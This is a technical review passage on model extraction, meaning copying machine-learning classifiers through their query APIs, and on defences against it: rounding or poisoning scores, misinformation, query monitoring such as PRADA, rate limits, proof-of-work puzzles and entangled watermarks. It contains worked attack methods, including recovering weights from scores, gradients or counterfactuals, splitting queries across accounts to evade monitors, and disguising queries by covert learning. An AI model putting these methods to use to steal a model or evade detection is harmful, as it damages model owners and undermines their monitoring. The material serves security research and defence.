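Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that few stated clearly what the attacker knew. They sorted the attacks by the attacker's data (four types), the form of the target's answers (three types) and whether the copy had the same design as the target. This gives 24 combinations, and they argue that only attacks within the same combination are comparable. No combination contained more than 11 papers, and a quarter contained none.

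Attacks called data-free may differ in important ways. Some papers use the term only if the attacker uses no real pictures at any stage, while others allow real pictures for training the generator. The attack with Stable Diffusion pictures counts as data-free under the looser definition, although the generator's developers trained it on real images and the copies started from ImageNet weights. Its best label-only result with 10,000 queries was 78.5% accuracy. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber describe this as comparable to attacks that used millions of queries. It matches some of them, but others reached 84.5% and 87.9% with labels alone, and their attackers may not have started with pretrained models.

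Papers also often omit details of pretraining. Of the 47 papers, only 18 state whether the copy started from pretrained weights, and only seven state whether the target did. Since pretraining alone may raise fidelity by 30 points at 1,000 queries, readers can't tell whether a better result comes from a better attack or a better starting point.

The choice of measure causes similar problems. Many papers give the copy's accuracy but not its fidelity. Those that measure transferability, the share of misleading inputs that work on both models, set the maximum change to an input anywhere from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger changes generally transfer more easily. Nearly all the papers also rely on small, simple images. At least 45 use CIFAR-10, handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and none attacks a vision transformer, one of the designs that now lead on CIFAR-10.

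Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- state what data, answers, pretrained models and query budget the attacker has
- check whether the attacker's pictures overlap with the target's
- report both accuracy and fidelity, along with the target's own accuracy
- count the queries used to check the copy as well as those used to train it
- relate the number of queries to the size of the target or the difficulty of its task
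- test each part of a new attack separately
- publish their code and their negative results

The review recommends comparing a new attack with earlier attacks that make the same assumptions and with simpler versions of itself. These comparisons can show which attack works better, but finding out whether the attacker needed the target at all requires a comparison with a network trained without the target's answers.

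## Limiting or distorting what each answer reveals

A model's owner can limit how much information each answer contains. An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂N bits. A two-class label carries at most one bit, a score with two decimal places (101 possible values) at most 6.7, and a score with four decimal places at most 13.3. The largest logistic regression that Tramèr and colleagues copied had 113 parameters. Recovering each parameter to three digits takes about 1,130 bits, which requires at least 1,130 labels or 170 two-decimal scores. Real attacks need more queries because the attacker can partly predict many of the answers, and those answers carry less information. The label-only attack on these models took up to 5,650 queries.

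How much honest users lose depends on how they use the answers. A shop deciding whether to accept a payment needs only the label. A fraud team that can review 50 of 1,000 flagged payments needs scores to decide which 50. A hospital that follows up every patient with a risk above 10% can't use a label that changes at 50%. Letting users set their own threshold would solve the hospital's problem, but an attacker could then send the same patient's data with seven different thresholds and work out the score to two decimal places.

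### Dropping and rounding scores

Of the five machine learning platforms that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2016, only PredictionIO returned no scores. Amazon's scores had 16 significant digits. These formats are ten years old, and current services may return more or less detail.

Dropping the scores meant that copying linear models took 50 to 100 times as many queries. The effect on neural networks varies more. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) attacked six image classifiers with 50,000 queries each. When the targets returned only the top label, the Knockoff Nets copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier lost 0.2% in accuracy, while the copy of a classifier of 200 bird species lost up to 23.4%. Atli and colleagues found a much larger loss on CIFAR-10.

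Rounding is a milder restriction. The table shows rounding applied to the logistic regression with weights (2, −1) and offset 0.5, again using the queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The last column gives the value of the second feature at which the copy's class changes when the first feature is 1. The target's class changes at 2.5.

| Decimal places | Scores returned | Copy's weights | Copy's offset | Class changes at |
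|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6225, 0.9241, 0.3775 | (2.00, −1.00) | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.62, 0.92, 0.38 | (1.95, −0.98) | 0.49 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | (1.79, −0.81) | 0.41 | 2.71 |

Few customers would notice a score rounded from 0.6225 to 0.62, but an attacker can still build a good copy of the model from scores with two decimal places. Rounding to one decimal place makes the copy noticeably worse, but it also leaves a fraud team with only 11 possible scores for its 1,000 payments.

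An attacker can reduce the rounding error further by choosing inputs that are far apart. The target's scores at (0, 0) and (10, 20) both round to 0.62. Scores that round to 0.62 have log-odds within 0.043 of each other, so 10w₁ + 20w₂ must be within 0.043 of zero, and w₁ + 2w₂ must be within 0.0043 of zero. Two rounded answers give the ratio of the weights almost exactly. The attacker has to avoid extreme scores, though. At (3, 0) the true score of 0.9985 rounds to 1.00, and the log-odds of 1 are infinite.

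Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the outputs of softmax models. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used labels alone.

Rounding had mixed results for decision trees. Path-finding uses scores to tell leaves apart, and rounding gives more leaves the same score. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four decimal places severely undermined the attack. For the tax pattern and email importance trees, the attack worked as well as before until scores were rounded to two decimal places.

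Rounding the scores did not protect regression trees, because an attacker could distinguish the leaves using only the predicted numbers. The owner could round the predictions too, but that would make the output customers pay for less accurate.

### Refusing incomplete inputs

An owner can also refuse inputs with blank features. Extracting a BigML tree that predicted answers to a social survey took 2,752 queries when blanks were allowed and 7,434 when they were not. Refusing such inputs would have stopped Tramèr and colleagues from isolating individual weights on Amazon's service.

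However, honest customers often have incomplete records and would have to guess the missing values or go without a prediction. BigML could have stopped part of the leak with less inconvenience to them by no longer listing the features the tree had tested, since a customer who only wants a prediction doesn't need that list.

### Gradients as explanations

Some explanations show how strongly each feature influences a prediction. A common measure is the gradient, the list of slopes of the model's output with respect to each feature. If a linear model returns 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, its gradient is (2, −1) at every input, so a single explanation reveals both weights.

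Logistic regression requires one more step, because the gradient of its score p is p(1 − p) times the weights. At (0, 0), p is 0.6225 and the gradient is (0.470, −0.235). Dividing the gradient by 0.6225 × 0.3775, or 0.235, gives the weights, (2, −1), and the log-odds of the score give the offset, 0.5. One score and one gradient are enough to recover the model, however many features it has.

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues extended this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They compared the gradients on either side of each boundary where a neuron switches on or off, which differ by a multiple of that neuron's weights. Extracting a network with h hidden neurons takes on the order of h log h queries if the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. Without gradients, an attacker needs roughly d times as many queries, where d is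 the number of input features.

They also trained copies to match the target's gradients as well as its scores. For a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after ten queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. Gradients helped less with two larger, standard CIFAR-10 networks, whose copies needed about a tenth as many queries to reach 75% accuracy. Averaging each gradient over slightly altered versions of the input, which produces cleaner visualizations, made practically no difference to the attack.

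Extraction with gradients takes fewer queries partly because each answer contains more numbers. A gradient for a digit picture contains 784 numbers, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840, compared with 10,000 in a thousand sets of ten class scores. Limiting the number of queries does little if each answer is this large.

Even if a service withholds gradients, an attacker can estimate them from precise scores. Milli and colleagues showed that their method for one-hidden-layer networks still works with such estimates, though each gradient requires one extra query per feature.

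Oksuz and colleagues describe MEGEX, a later data-free attack that uses gradients to train its generator. Its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 81.13% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while a repeat of Data-Free Model Extraction needed 20 million. Oksuz and colleagues caution that many such comparisons change the attack's design along with the explanations. In one study they review that kept its design largely fixed, adding explanations to scores raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10.

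### Counterfactuals and how to blur them

Counterfactual explanations, the small changes that would have reversed a decision, can reveal an entire linear classifier or decision tree, and they also help in training imitations. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Aïvodji and co-workers copied an income classifier to about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries, knowing only how common each value of each feature was. Offering several different counterfactuals per applicant made the attack stronger, but it also helps applicants by giving them a choice of what to change.

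A lender could suggest a slightly larger change than necessary, so that the applicant would still qualify after a small error. This barely hinders an attacker. The suggested point no longer lies on the boundary, but if the lender measures the change by straight-line distance, its direction is still at right angles to the boundary. Otto and colleagues proved that one such explanation and one ordinary query are then enough to recover the boundary. If the lender instead adds up the changes in each feature, the attacker needs d + 1 explanations and d + 1 queries, where d is the number of features.

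Adding noise has had mixed results. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues cite, distorting the explanations changed the accuracy of copied image classifiers by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, a generator with formal privacy guarantees produced counterfactuals that barely helped the attacker but were still somewhat useful to applicants.

### The legal duty to explain

Lenders in the European Union can't simply stop explaining their decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet failed to give her the meaningful information about the assessment's logic that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. An Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what the company had to disclose.

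The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises its ruling in case C-203/22. Customers must be able to understand which of their personal data a company used and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell them the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access when an explanation would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the competent authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

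The judgment doesn't require a company to publish its model. The Court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, a 2025 commentary on the judgment, notes that a detailed description of every step would not be adequate either.

Even so, a thorough answer to one person can reveal a linear model. Suppose the positive class in the running example means refusal, and the lender has refused an applicant at (1, 0). It tells the applicant that either lowering the first feature by 1.25 or raising the second by 2.5 would have led to approval. The applicant can set the second weight to −1, because scaling all the parameters changes no decision. Raising the second feature by 2.5 then lowers the total by 2.5, to zero, so the total at (1, 0) must be 2.5. The first weight is 2.5/1.25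 = 2, and the offset is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. With more features, the same calculation works if the lender gives the necessary change for each one.

The Court did not require such a complete list. A lender could mention only the one or two most important features and round the changes, which may also make the explanation easier to understand. The right to an explanation also concerns a decision about a particular person, so it doesn't oblige the lender to explain its answers about thousands of invented applicants, although real applicants could pool their explanations.

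### Poisoning the scores

An owner can also falsify scores instead of withholding them. Orekondy and colleagues, who also published the Knockoff Nets attack, designed Prediction Poisoning to degrade any network trained on the answers.

When a network trains on an example, the scores determine the direction in which its weights move. The defender calculates this direction for the true scores, and then for each class as if that class had a score of 100%. It then shifts the true scores partway towards the class whose direction differs most from the true one. The defender doesn't have the attacker's network, so it uses a randomly initialised network for these calculations. To protect honest users, it limits the total change to the scores.

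Suppose a model scores a picture as 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% fox, and the poison assigns 100% to fox. A mixture of 70% true scores and 30% poison gives 49% cat, 17.5% dog and 33.5% fox. The top label is still cat, but a network trained on this answer learns to score fox far too high. With equal parts of each, fox becomes the top label, and honest users get a wrong answer too.

In experiments by Orekondy and colleagues, when the defence lowered the target's accuracy by 1% to 2%, it reduced the copies' accuracy by 30% to 53% for handwritten digits and by 13% to 28% for bird species. They also report that the defence multiplied the attacker's error rate by up to 85. That figure makes the defence look more effective than it is, because among the undefended copies they list, only the best digit copy, at 0.9%, had an error rate low enough to multiply by 85 without exceeding 100%.

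The defence treats every query separately, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. But it also applies to every customer, so those who rely on the scores to rank cases or estimate losses receive distorted numbers, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure that harm.

The owner can distort the scores without ever changing the top label. But an attacker can discard the scores and train on the labels alone, losing little accuracy on tasks such as CIFAR-10. The owner has to return some wrong labels to mislead this attacker, and honest users receive them too.

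### False answers to unusual inputs

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, tried to give false answers only to attackers. They observed that attackers often send pictures unlike the target's training data, such as cat photos sent to a dog-breed classifier. The target tends to be less confident about these pictures, so a low highest score can be a warning sign.

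One defence uses a detector to judge how familiar each input looks. The service returns the real model's answer when an input looks familiar, and gradually switches to a second model as inputs look less familiar. The second model gives wrong answers that are unrelated to the true ones.

This defense reduced the copies' accuracy by up to 40%, while the target lost less than 0.5% on ordinary test pictures. On a set of 17 kinds of flower, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time, the copy was right 14.3% of the time, compared with 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning with a similar loss of accuracy for users. Each query took less than twice the usual computation, whereas Prediction Poisoning calculates several gradients per answer.

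The defence fails if the attacker has suitable pictures. Kariyappa and Qureshi assumed that the attacker lacks them, but a spammer or a competitor in the same business will usually have realistic inputs.

How often users get false answers also depends on who they are. Test pictures resemble the training data by design, so few of them trigger false answers. But a legitimate query from a clinic with a different scanner, or from a patient with a rare condition, could look suspicious. The service would then return a deliberately wrong answer without warning, which would be hard to justify in medicine or lending.

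### Noise near the decision boundary

Label-only attacks depend on finding points on the decision boundary, so a defender can add noise only to the answers for inputs near it. Suppose 5% of loan applicants are close to the boundary, and the service reverses the model's decision for a random 30% of them. If the model's decisions were correct in 55% of these borderline cases, the service's answers are now correct in about 52%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.15 points because the model was barely better than chance on these cases. But 1.5% of all applicants receive the opposite of the model's decision, which few lenders could justify to a customer or a court.

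If the defender adds new random noise to each answer, the attacker can repeat a query and average the noise away. When each answer has a 30% chance of being reversed, the majority of 25 answers to the same query is wrong less than 2% of the time. A defender can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same input, but the attacker can then send many slightly different inputs. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes this as the Smoothing Attack, which averages the answers to several altered versions of each picture.

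An attacker who knows about the noise can use it to find the boundary. In the running example, with the second feature at 0, the class changes at −0.25. If the service reverses some answers between −0.35 and −0.15, the attacker only has to find both ends of the range where answers are unreliable and take the midpoint.

*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) applies boundary noise to systems that predict costs and return the best decision, such as which delivery route to take. Near a boundary, two decisions are almost equally good, so swapping them makes the result only slightly worse for the user. The paper proves a limit on this loss. In its experiments, which include a video recommendation task, the noise increased the error of the tested attacks within the query budgets tried. The paper leaves attackers who model the defence to future work.

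A defender can also add noise to the inputs before the model processes them. *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing* (Grana, 2020) showed that, for linear and logistic regression, well-chosen input noise can prevent an attacker from recovering the true parameters even with unlimited queries. Averaging the answers to repeated queries doesn't always help the attacker, because the average can still differ from the model's answer to the original input.

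The choice of noise matters, though. Suppose the service adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 to each feature in the running example. The averaged scores are closer to one half than the true ones, so the attacker would estimate weights of about (1.25, −0.62) and an offset of 0.31. These values are all too small by the same factor, so the copy's decision boundary is still correct. For linear regression, noise that averages to zero and doesn't depend on the input cancels out when the attacker averages enough answers.

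### Undoing a known distortion

Attackers can also try to calculate the true answer from the false one. Suppose an attacker receives the poisoned scores of 49% cat, 17.5% dog and 33.5% fox, and knows that the defender shrank the true scores to 70% of their size and added 30 points to one class. There are three possibilities:

- If the 30 points went to fox, the true scores were 70%, 25% and 5%.
- If they went to cat, the true scores were about 27%, 25% and 48%.
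- They can't have gone to dog, because its score would have been negative.

A rough copy trained on earlier answers could probably classify the picture as a cat or a fox. In practice the size of the distortion varies from one answer to the next, so the attacker has to learn how to reverse it. D-DAE, an attack from 2023, does this by applying known defences to models the attacker has trained. This gives pairs of true and distorted scores, which the attacker uses to train another network to recover the true scores from the distorted ones. A similar network, trained on the same kind of data, predicts which defence the target uses.

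No network can reliably reverse a distortion that turns many different true answers into the same released answer. Rounding does this, but it discards information regardless of whether an attacker could use it. ModelGuard (Tang and co-workers, 2024) chooses the distortion by optimisation. It looks for scores that reveal as little as possible about the true ones, even to an attacker with a good recovery method, while staying within a set distance of them. This makes the scores less useful to an attacker, but correct top labels can still provide a usable training set.

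### Why private training doesn't prevent copying

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about what a computation reveals. In its usual form, it protects the people in the training data. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Developers provide this guarantee by adding noise during training.

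Once training ends, however, the model is an ordinary function. Suppose private training changes the weights from (2, −1) to (1.8, −1.1) and the offset from 0.5 to 0.6. Three queries with precise scores recover the new numbers as easily as the old ones. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme example of a training algorithm that ignores the data and sets every parameter to zero. It is perfectly private because no record affects the result, but an attacker can still copy the model exactly.

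Training a model with differential privacy still limits what a copy can disclose about any one training record, because anything calculated from the model's answers has the same privacy guarantee. This matters if the attacker's real aim is membership inference. It doesn't protect an owner against lost sales or evasion, and the noise it adds usually makes the model less accurate.

To protect the model itself, its owner would have to apply the guarantee to the parameters, so that no answer lets an attacker distinguish between models with slightly different weights. Tramèr and colleagues proposed this in 2016 but left open how it would work. One difficulty is that the losses add up. If each answer has an ε of 0.1, the simple sum after 1,000 answers is 100, which is no protection in practice. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but a commercial service may answer millions of queries.

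### Tests against attackers who know the defence

A defence that works only while attackers are unaware of it offers little lasting protection, since attackers can read the same papers as the defender. Recent surveys suggest that researchers still too seldom test defences against attackers who know about them. Oksuz and colleagues found that evaluations of defences that alter explanations often assume an attacker who doesn't adapt by averaging repeated answers or switching to explanations derived from the target's predictions.

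Protecting one kind of output can leave another exposed. MemGuard, a defence against membership inference, distorts confidence scores but not explanations. Attacks that used the explanations could still tell training records from others well, scoring 0.872 to 0.885 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A service that returns both scores and explanations therefore has to test them together.

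Wang and Luan's 2026 survey still lists altering outputs as a main defence. Some systems alter outputs only for abnormal queries, so they must be able to recognise an attacker's queries. Other defences in the survey change how the owner trains the model, so that its answers are less useful for training a copy.

Researchers working on language models have begun to test defenses against informed attackers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) includes attackers who paraphrase the protected answers, or translate them into French and back, before training on them. An equivalent test for classifiers would give the attacker the defender's published method, a realistic set of inputs and the option of using labels alone. It would also count the honest users who received a changed answer, because a small loss of average accuracy can hide a large number of reversed decisions.

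## Detecting extraction and proving it afterwards

Withholding or distorting answers affects honest customers too. An owner who wants to return full and correct answers can instead watch for extraction, make large numbers of queries more expensive, or prepare evidence that would later identify a copy. Wang and Luan class query monitoring and watermarks as passive defences because neither stops extraction directly. They give the owner a warning or evidence, which someone still has to act on.

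### Testing whether queries look natural

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a test that looks at how each client's queries relate to one another instead of judging queries one at a time. It has four steps:

1. When a query arrives, find its distance from the nearest of the client's earlier queries that the model put in the same class. For pictures, this is the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values.
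2. Collect these distances until there are more than 100.
3. Remove extreme values and calculate the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 if the remaining distances follow a bell curve and lower if they don't.
4. Raise an alarm if the statistic is below a chosen threshold.

The distances between an honest client's pictures form roughly a bell curve. In contrast, the 2017 attack by Papernot and co-workers makes new queries by altering earlier ones by a fixed step. For handwritten digits, it changes each of 784 pixels by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an altered picture is at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its original. Many distances are then nearly equal, which lowers the statistic.

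Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier. The table shows how many queries each attack made before PRADA raised an alarm.

| Target | Threshold | False alarms | Boundary search | Papernot attack | Larger steps | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | Not tested |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
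| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

PRADA usually detected an attack soon after the attacker switched from real or random pictures to specially made ones. The Papernot attack on the digit classifier began with 100 real pictures, and PRADA detected it 20 queries later. At the two lower thresholds, PRADA missed an attack on the traffic-sign classifier because the attack's larger steps happened to make the distances between queries look natural.

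Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack, but the 0.1% false-alarm rate in the last row excludes one group of simulated clients. These clients sent series of photographs of the same sign from a decreasing distance, as a self-driving car would. Such photographs are unusually similar, and they set off many false alarms at this threshold. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA might not be reliable in every setting.

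The false-alarm rates are per block of 50 queries, so the share of honest clients who trigger at least one alarm could be higher. At 0.6% per block, an honest client who sends 6,000 queries would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms fell at random. The 0.0% rate for digits comes from only 15 simulated clients. Even if those clients were independent, the true share of honest clients who would trigger an alarm could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

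### Natural queries and multiple accounts

PRADA looks for signs of artificial queries, so an attacker can avoid it by sending real pictures. *D-ADD* reports that the test is unsuitable for detecting Knockoff Nets, which uses ordinary photographs, and some attacks that use generated pictures. Other detectors, like the one in Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, look for unfamiliar inputs. SAME, a 2024 method that Wang and Luan describe, uses a network to compress and reconstruct each query, and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning sign. These detectors also miss attackers whose pictures resemble the model's usual inputs.

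Attacks on simpler models often leave clearer traces. An attacker using binary search sends a series of inputs that close in on a threshold, which few customers would do. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes a monitor for decision trees that looks for such sequences, and tests two responses, blocking the client and returning random answers. But an attacker who solves a logistic regression from 41 random inputs leaves no such sequence to find.

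An attacker can also hide artificial queries among harmless ones. Juuti and colleagues calculated that an attacker who knew PRADA's threshold would need three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself used to make the distances look natural. One attack on the digit classifier needed 14,274 extra queries to hide 1,600 useful ones, which would bring the cost to about $8 at Google's 2016 minimum price. These query counts are lower bounds, because the researchers chose suitable distances without producing pictures to match them, and several simple ways of making such pictures failed.

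Attackers can evade detection more easily by using more accounts. PRADA doesn't start testing until it has more than 100 distances from a client, so someone with 17 accounts could send 1,600 queries without any account reaching that number. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts defeat the test. Monitoring all accounts together is possible but difficult, because honest customers also behave alike. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found in experiments on chatbot traffic that monitoring each account separately caught almost no campaigns spread over 50 accounts.

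### Ten extractors among 100,000 clients

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if extraction is rare. Suppose ten of a service's 100,000 clients are extracting its model. A monitor that detects 95% of extractors and wrongly flags 1% of honest clients would flag nine or ten extractors and about 1,000 honest clients.

| | Extractors | Honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 1,000 |
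| Not flagged | 0.5 | 98,990 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the clients the monitor flags is an extractor. If the service blocked them all, it would lose about 100 honest customers for each extractor it stopped. Having staff spend half an hour on each alert instead would take about 500 hours.

The monitor could flag only about one honest client in 10,500 if half of its alerts are to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is this low would require testing it on about 31,500 honest clients with no false alarms.

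A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, flagging only clients who fail both checks would catch nine extractors and ten honest clients. Two tests of the same queries are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes, since an honest client with unusual data may fail both. Payment details or proof of identity would be more useful as a second check. The owner can also respond to a weak warning with a mild measure, such as a lower query limit, so that a false alarm does less harm.

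### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts every user, so the owner doesn't need to identify extractors. Its effect depends on how many queries the attack needs. The table shows how a limit of 1,000 queries per account per day would affect attacks described in earlier sections.

| Attack | Queries | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with scores | 41 | Less than a day | Less than a day |
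| CIFAR-10 classifier, suitable pictures | 250 | Less than a day | Less than a day |
| Credit-scoring tree | 1,150 | 2 days | Less than a day |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, unrelated photographs | 100,000 | 100 days | 1 day |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, generated pictures | 20 million | 55 years | 200 days |

Such a limit would stop only the attacks that need the most queries. It would also be too low for a bank that scores 50,000 payments a day, and a limit high enough for the bank would let it copy most of these models within two days. Limits work better where legitimate users need few queries and accounts are hard to obtain. For example, an insurer could allow each verified customer ten quotes a day.

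### Calibrated proof of work

A service can also make clients do some computing before it answers them. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses a puzzle from HashCash, a system designed to deter floods of unwanted requests. The client has to find a piece of text that, when added to the server's text and put through a scrambling function, produces a result that starts with a set number of binary zeros. The only known way to find it is trial and error. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts on average, and each further zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single calculation.

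The difficulty of the puzzles depends on how much the client seems to have learned. The owner trains many models on separate parts of the training data and has them vote on each query. If they agree, the answer reveals little about any part of the data, so the query gets a low score. The score is higher if they disagree. The server adds up each client's scores and compares the total with what it would expect from an honest client after the same number of queries. The puzzles get harder as the difference grows.

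These are the results for a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| MixMatch, suitable pictures | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Knockoff Nets, CIFAR-100 pictures | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Generated pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

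The first row shows the accuracy of a copy trained on the honest user's answers. The service returned every answer unchanged, and the honest user waited only 23% longer. But the most accurate copy also took only 23% longer to make, because MixMatch used the same kind of pictures as the honest user. Dziedzic and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the exact delay for each query, and found that the delay varies too little among suitable pictures for this to help. But an attacker using suitable pictures already waits no longer than an honest user.

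Puzzles can delay an attacker without adding much to the bill. If an hour on one processor core costs five cents, 24 hours of puzzles cost $1.20, compared with $15 for 30,000 queries at Google's 2016 minimum price. Attackers can also split the puzzles among several machines to shorten the wait.

The method penalizes unfamiliar inputs, so an honest customer with unusual data would probably face hard puzzles too. It also relies on totals for each account, which an attacker can keep low by opening more accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately, but leave this for future work.

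Some services offer encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that customers can use for their own tasks. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) explains that calibration is harder for encoders because their owners can't predict what honest customers will send, and because the outputs aren't probabilities from which to calculate a cost.

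### Covert learning

Researchers have also asked whether any monitor could reliably recognise extraction from queries alone. The main negative result builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which was motivated mainly by scientists whose experiments other people can watch. For example, a drug company might pay an outside laboratory to test molecules but not want the laboratory to discover what the company has learned. In model extraction, the attacker corresponds to the drug company and the monitor to the laboratory.

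A covert learner chooses queries that teach it something but look random to an observer. Suppose the target takes four bits, adds the first and third, and returns 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The extractor wants the answer for 1000, which shows whether the first bit counts. A monitor might notice such a regular query, so the extractor disguises it:

1. Send three random inputs, 0110, 1011 and 1101. The answers are 1, 0 and 1.
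2. Secretly choose the first and third of these inputs and add them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The result is 1011. Flip one bit at random, in this case the last, to get the mask 1010.
3. Add the mask to 1000 and send the result, 0010. The answer is 1.
4. Remove the contribution of the two chosen inputs. Their answers add up to 1 + 1 = 0, so the answer for 1000 is 1, and the first bit counts.

Flipping the last bit did not affect the result because the target ignores that bit. If the extractor had flipped the third bit, the result would have been wrong. The method flips only a small share of the bits so that most results are still usable.

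The monitor receives four random-looking inputs. To detect that the last one is a disguised query, it would have to identify which earlier inputs went into the mask, despite the flipped bit. This is easy with four bits, but for long inputs it is a version of the Learning Parity with Noise problem, for which no efficient algorithm is known. Canetti and Karchmer extended the technique to decision trees by using disguised queries to find which small groups of bits influence the answers. The resulting copy is nearly as good as the best possible tree of limited size.

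### What the theorem rules out

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer applied this to defences that monitor the distribution of a client's queries for signs of extraction. A defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors and prevents them from copying the model. Karchmer proved that for models equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size, no efficient defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound. The proof assumes that Learning Parity with Noise is very hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

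A monitor could still catch attackers who use cruder methods, because the theorem shows only that a suitable attack exists, not that real attackers use it. The theorem also doesn't apply to charging for queries, checking clients' identities or altering answers. An attack that is "efficient" in this theory could still need far more queries than a rate limit allows.

Detection also depends on the kind of input honest customers send. Canetti and Karchmer's disguised queries look like uniformly random inputs, so a lender whose customers send only realistic applications could reject most of them. Karchmer extended the method to some other distributions, but only if the features vary independently and the answer depends on very few of them. Real applicants' features don't vary independently. Older people, for instance, tend to have more work experience.

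The paper also gives an argument in favour of monitoring. Some models are hard to copy from random examples but easy to copy with chosen queries. A monitor would protect these models if it could force every client to send what amount to random examples. This doesn't work for decision trees, because covert learning uses queries that look random but let the extractor learn more than random ones would. It also doesn't work for models that are easy to copy from random examples, even without covert learning.

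### Why copies lose ordinary watermarks

*T2S* (2026) notes that malicious queries are hard to identify in practice, which limits defences that depend on recognising them. An owner who misses an extraction may later find the copy, for instance in a competitor's product, and then has to show that the competitor didn't develop the model independently. *T2S* proposes a watermark designed to survive extraction.

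The owner of a model can watermark it by training it to give surprising answers to a set of unusual inputs. For example, an image classifier might label any picture of a cat with a small white square in the corner as a truck. If a suspect model does the same, its developer probably copied the owner's model. Watermarking works well if someone steals the model's file, because the file contains the watermark.

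Extraction usually fails to copy a watermark, because the attacker has no reason to send the inputs that trigger it, such as pictures with white squares in the corner. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo et al., 2020) illustrates this with a small network. Its ordinary inputs are two numbers, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and it returns class 1 if their sum is above 1. As a watermark, it also returns class 1 whenever x₂ is −1. An attacker who sends only ordinary inputs obtains a copy that calculates 0.96x₁ + 1.08·max(0, x₂) − 1 and returns class 1 if the result is positive. This is close to the original rule for ordinary inputs, but when x₂ is −1 the result is at most −0.04, so the copy returns class 0 and does not contain the watermark.

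Exact extraction is different because an attacker who solves for every weight of a logistic regression also copies its peculiarities. Two independently trained models would hardly ever have the same weights to nine decimal places. An attacker can hide the copying by changing the weights slightly, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues found that networks tend to handle watermarked and ordinary inputs with different neurons, so a copy can learn the ordinary task without learning the watermark. They propose training the network to represent both kinds of input similarly. In the example above, the network would process cats with white squares much as it processes trucks. A copy that learns to recognise trucks from the target's answers then also tends to learn the watermark.

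On average, copies gave the watermark's answer on more than 38% of watermarked inputs, compared with less than 10% for earlier watermarks. The target lost at most 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average. The attacker in these tests had the target's training inputs, knew its design and knew that it contained a watermark, but didn't know what the watermark looked like. Jia and colleagues also report that methods for removing backdoors (hidden responses planted in a model) didn't work against entangled watermarks.

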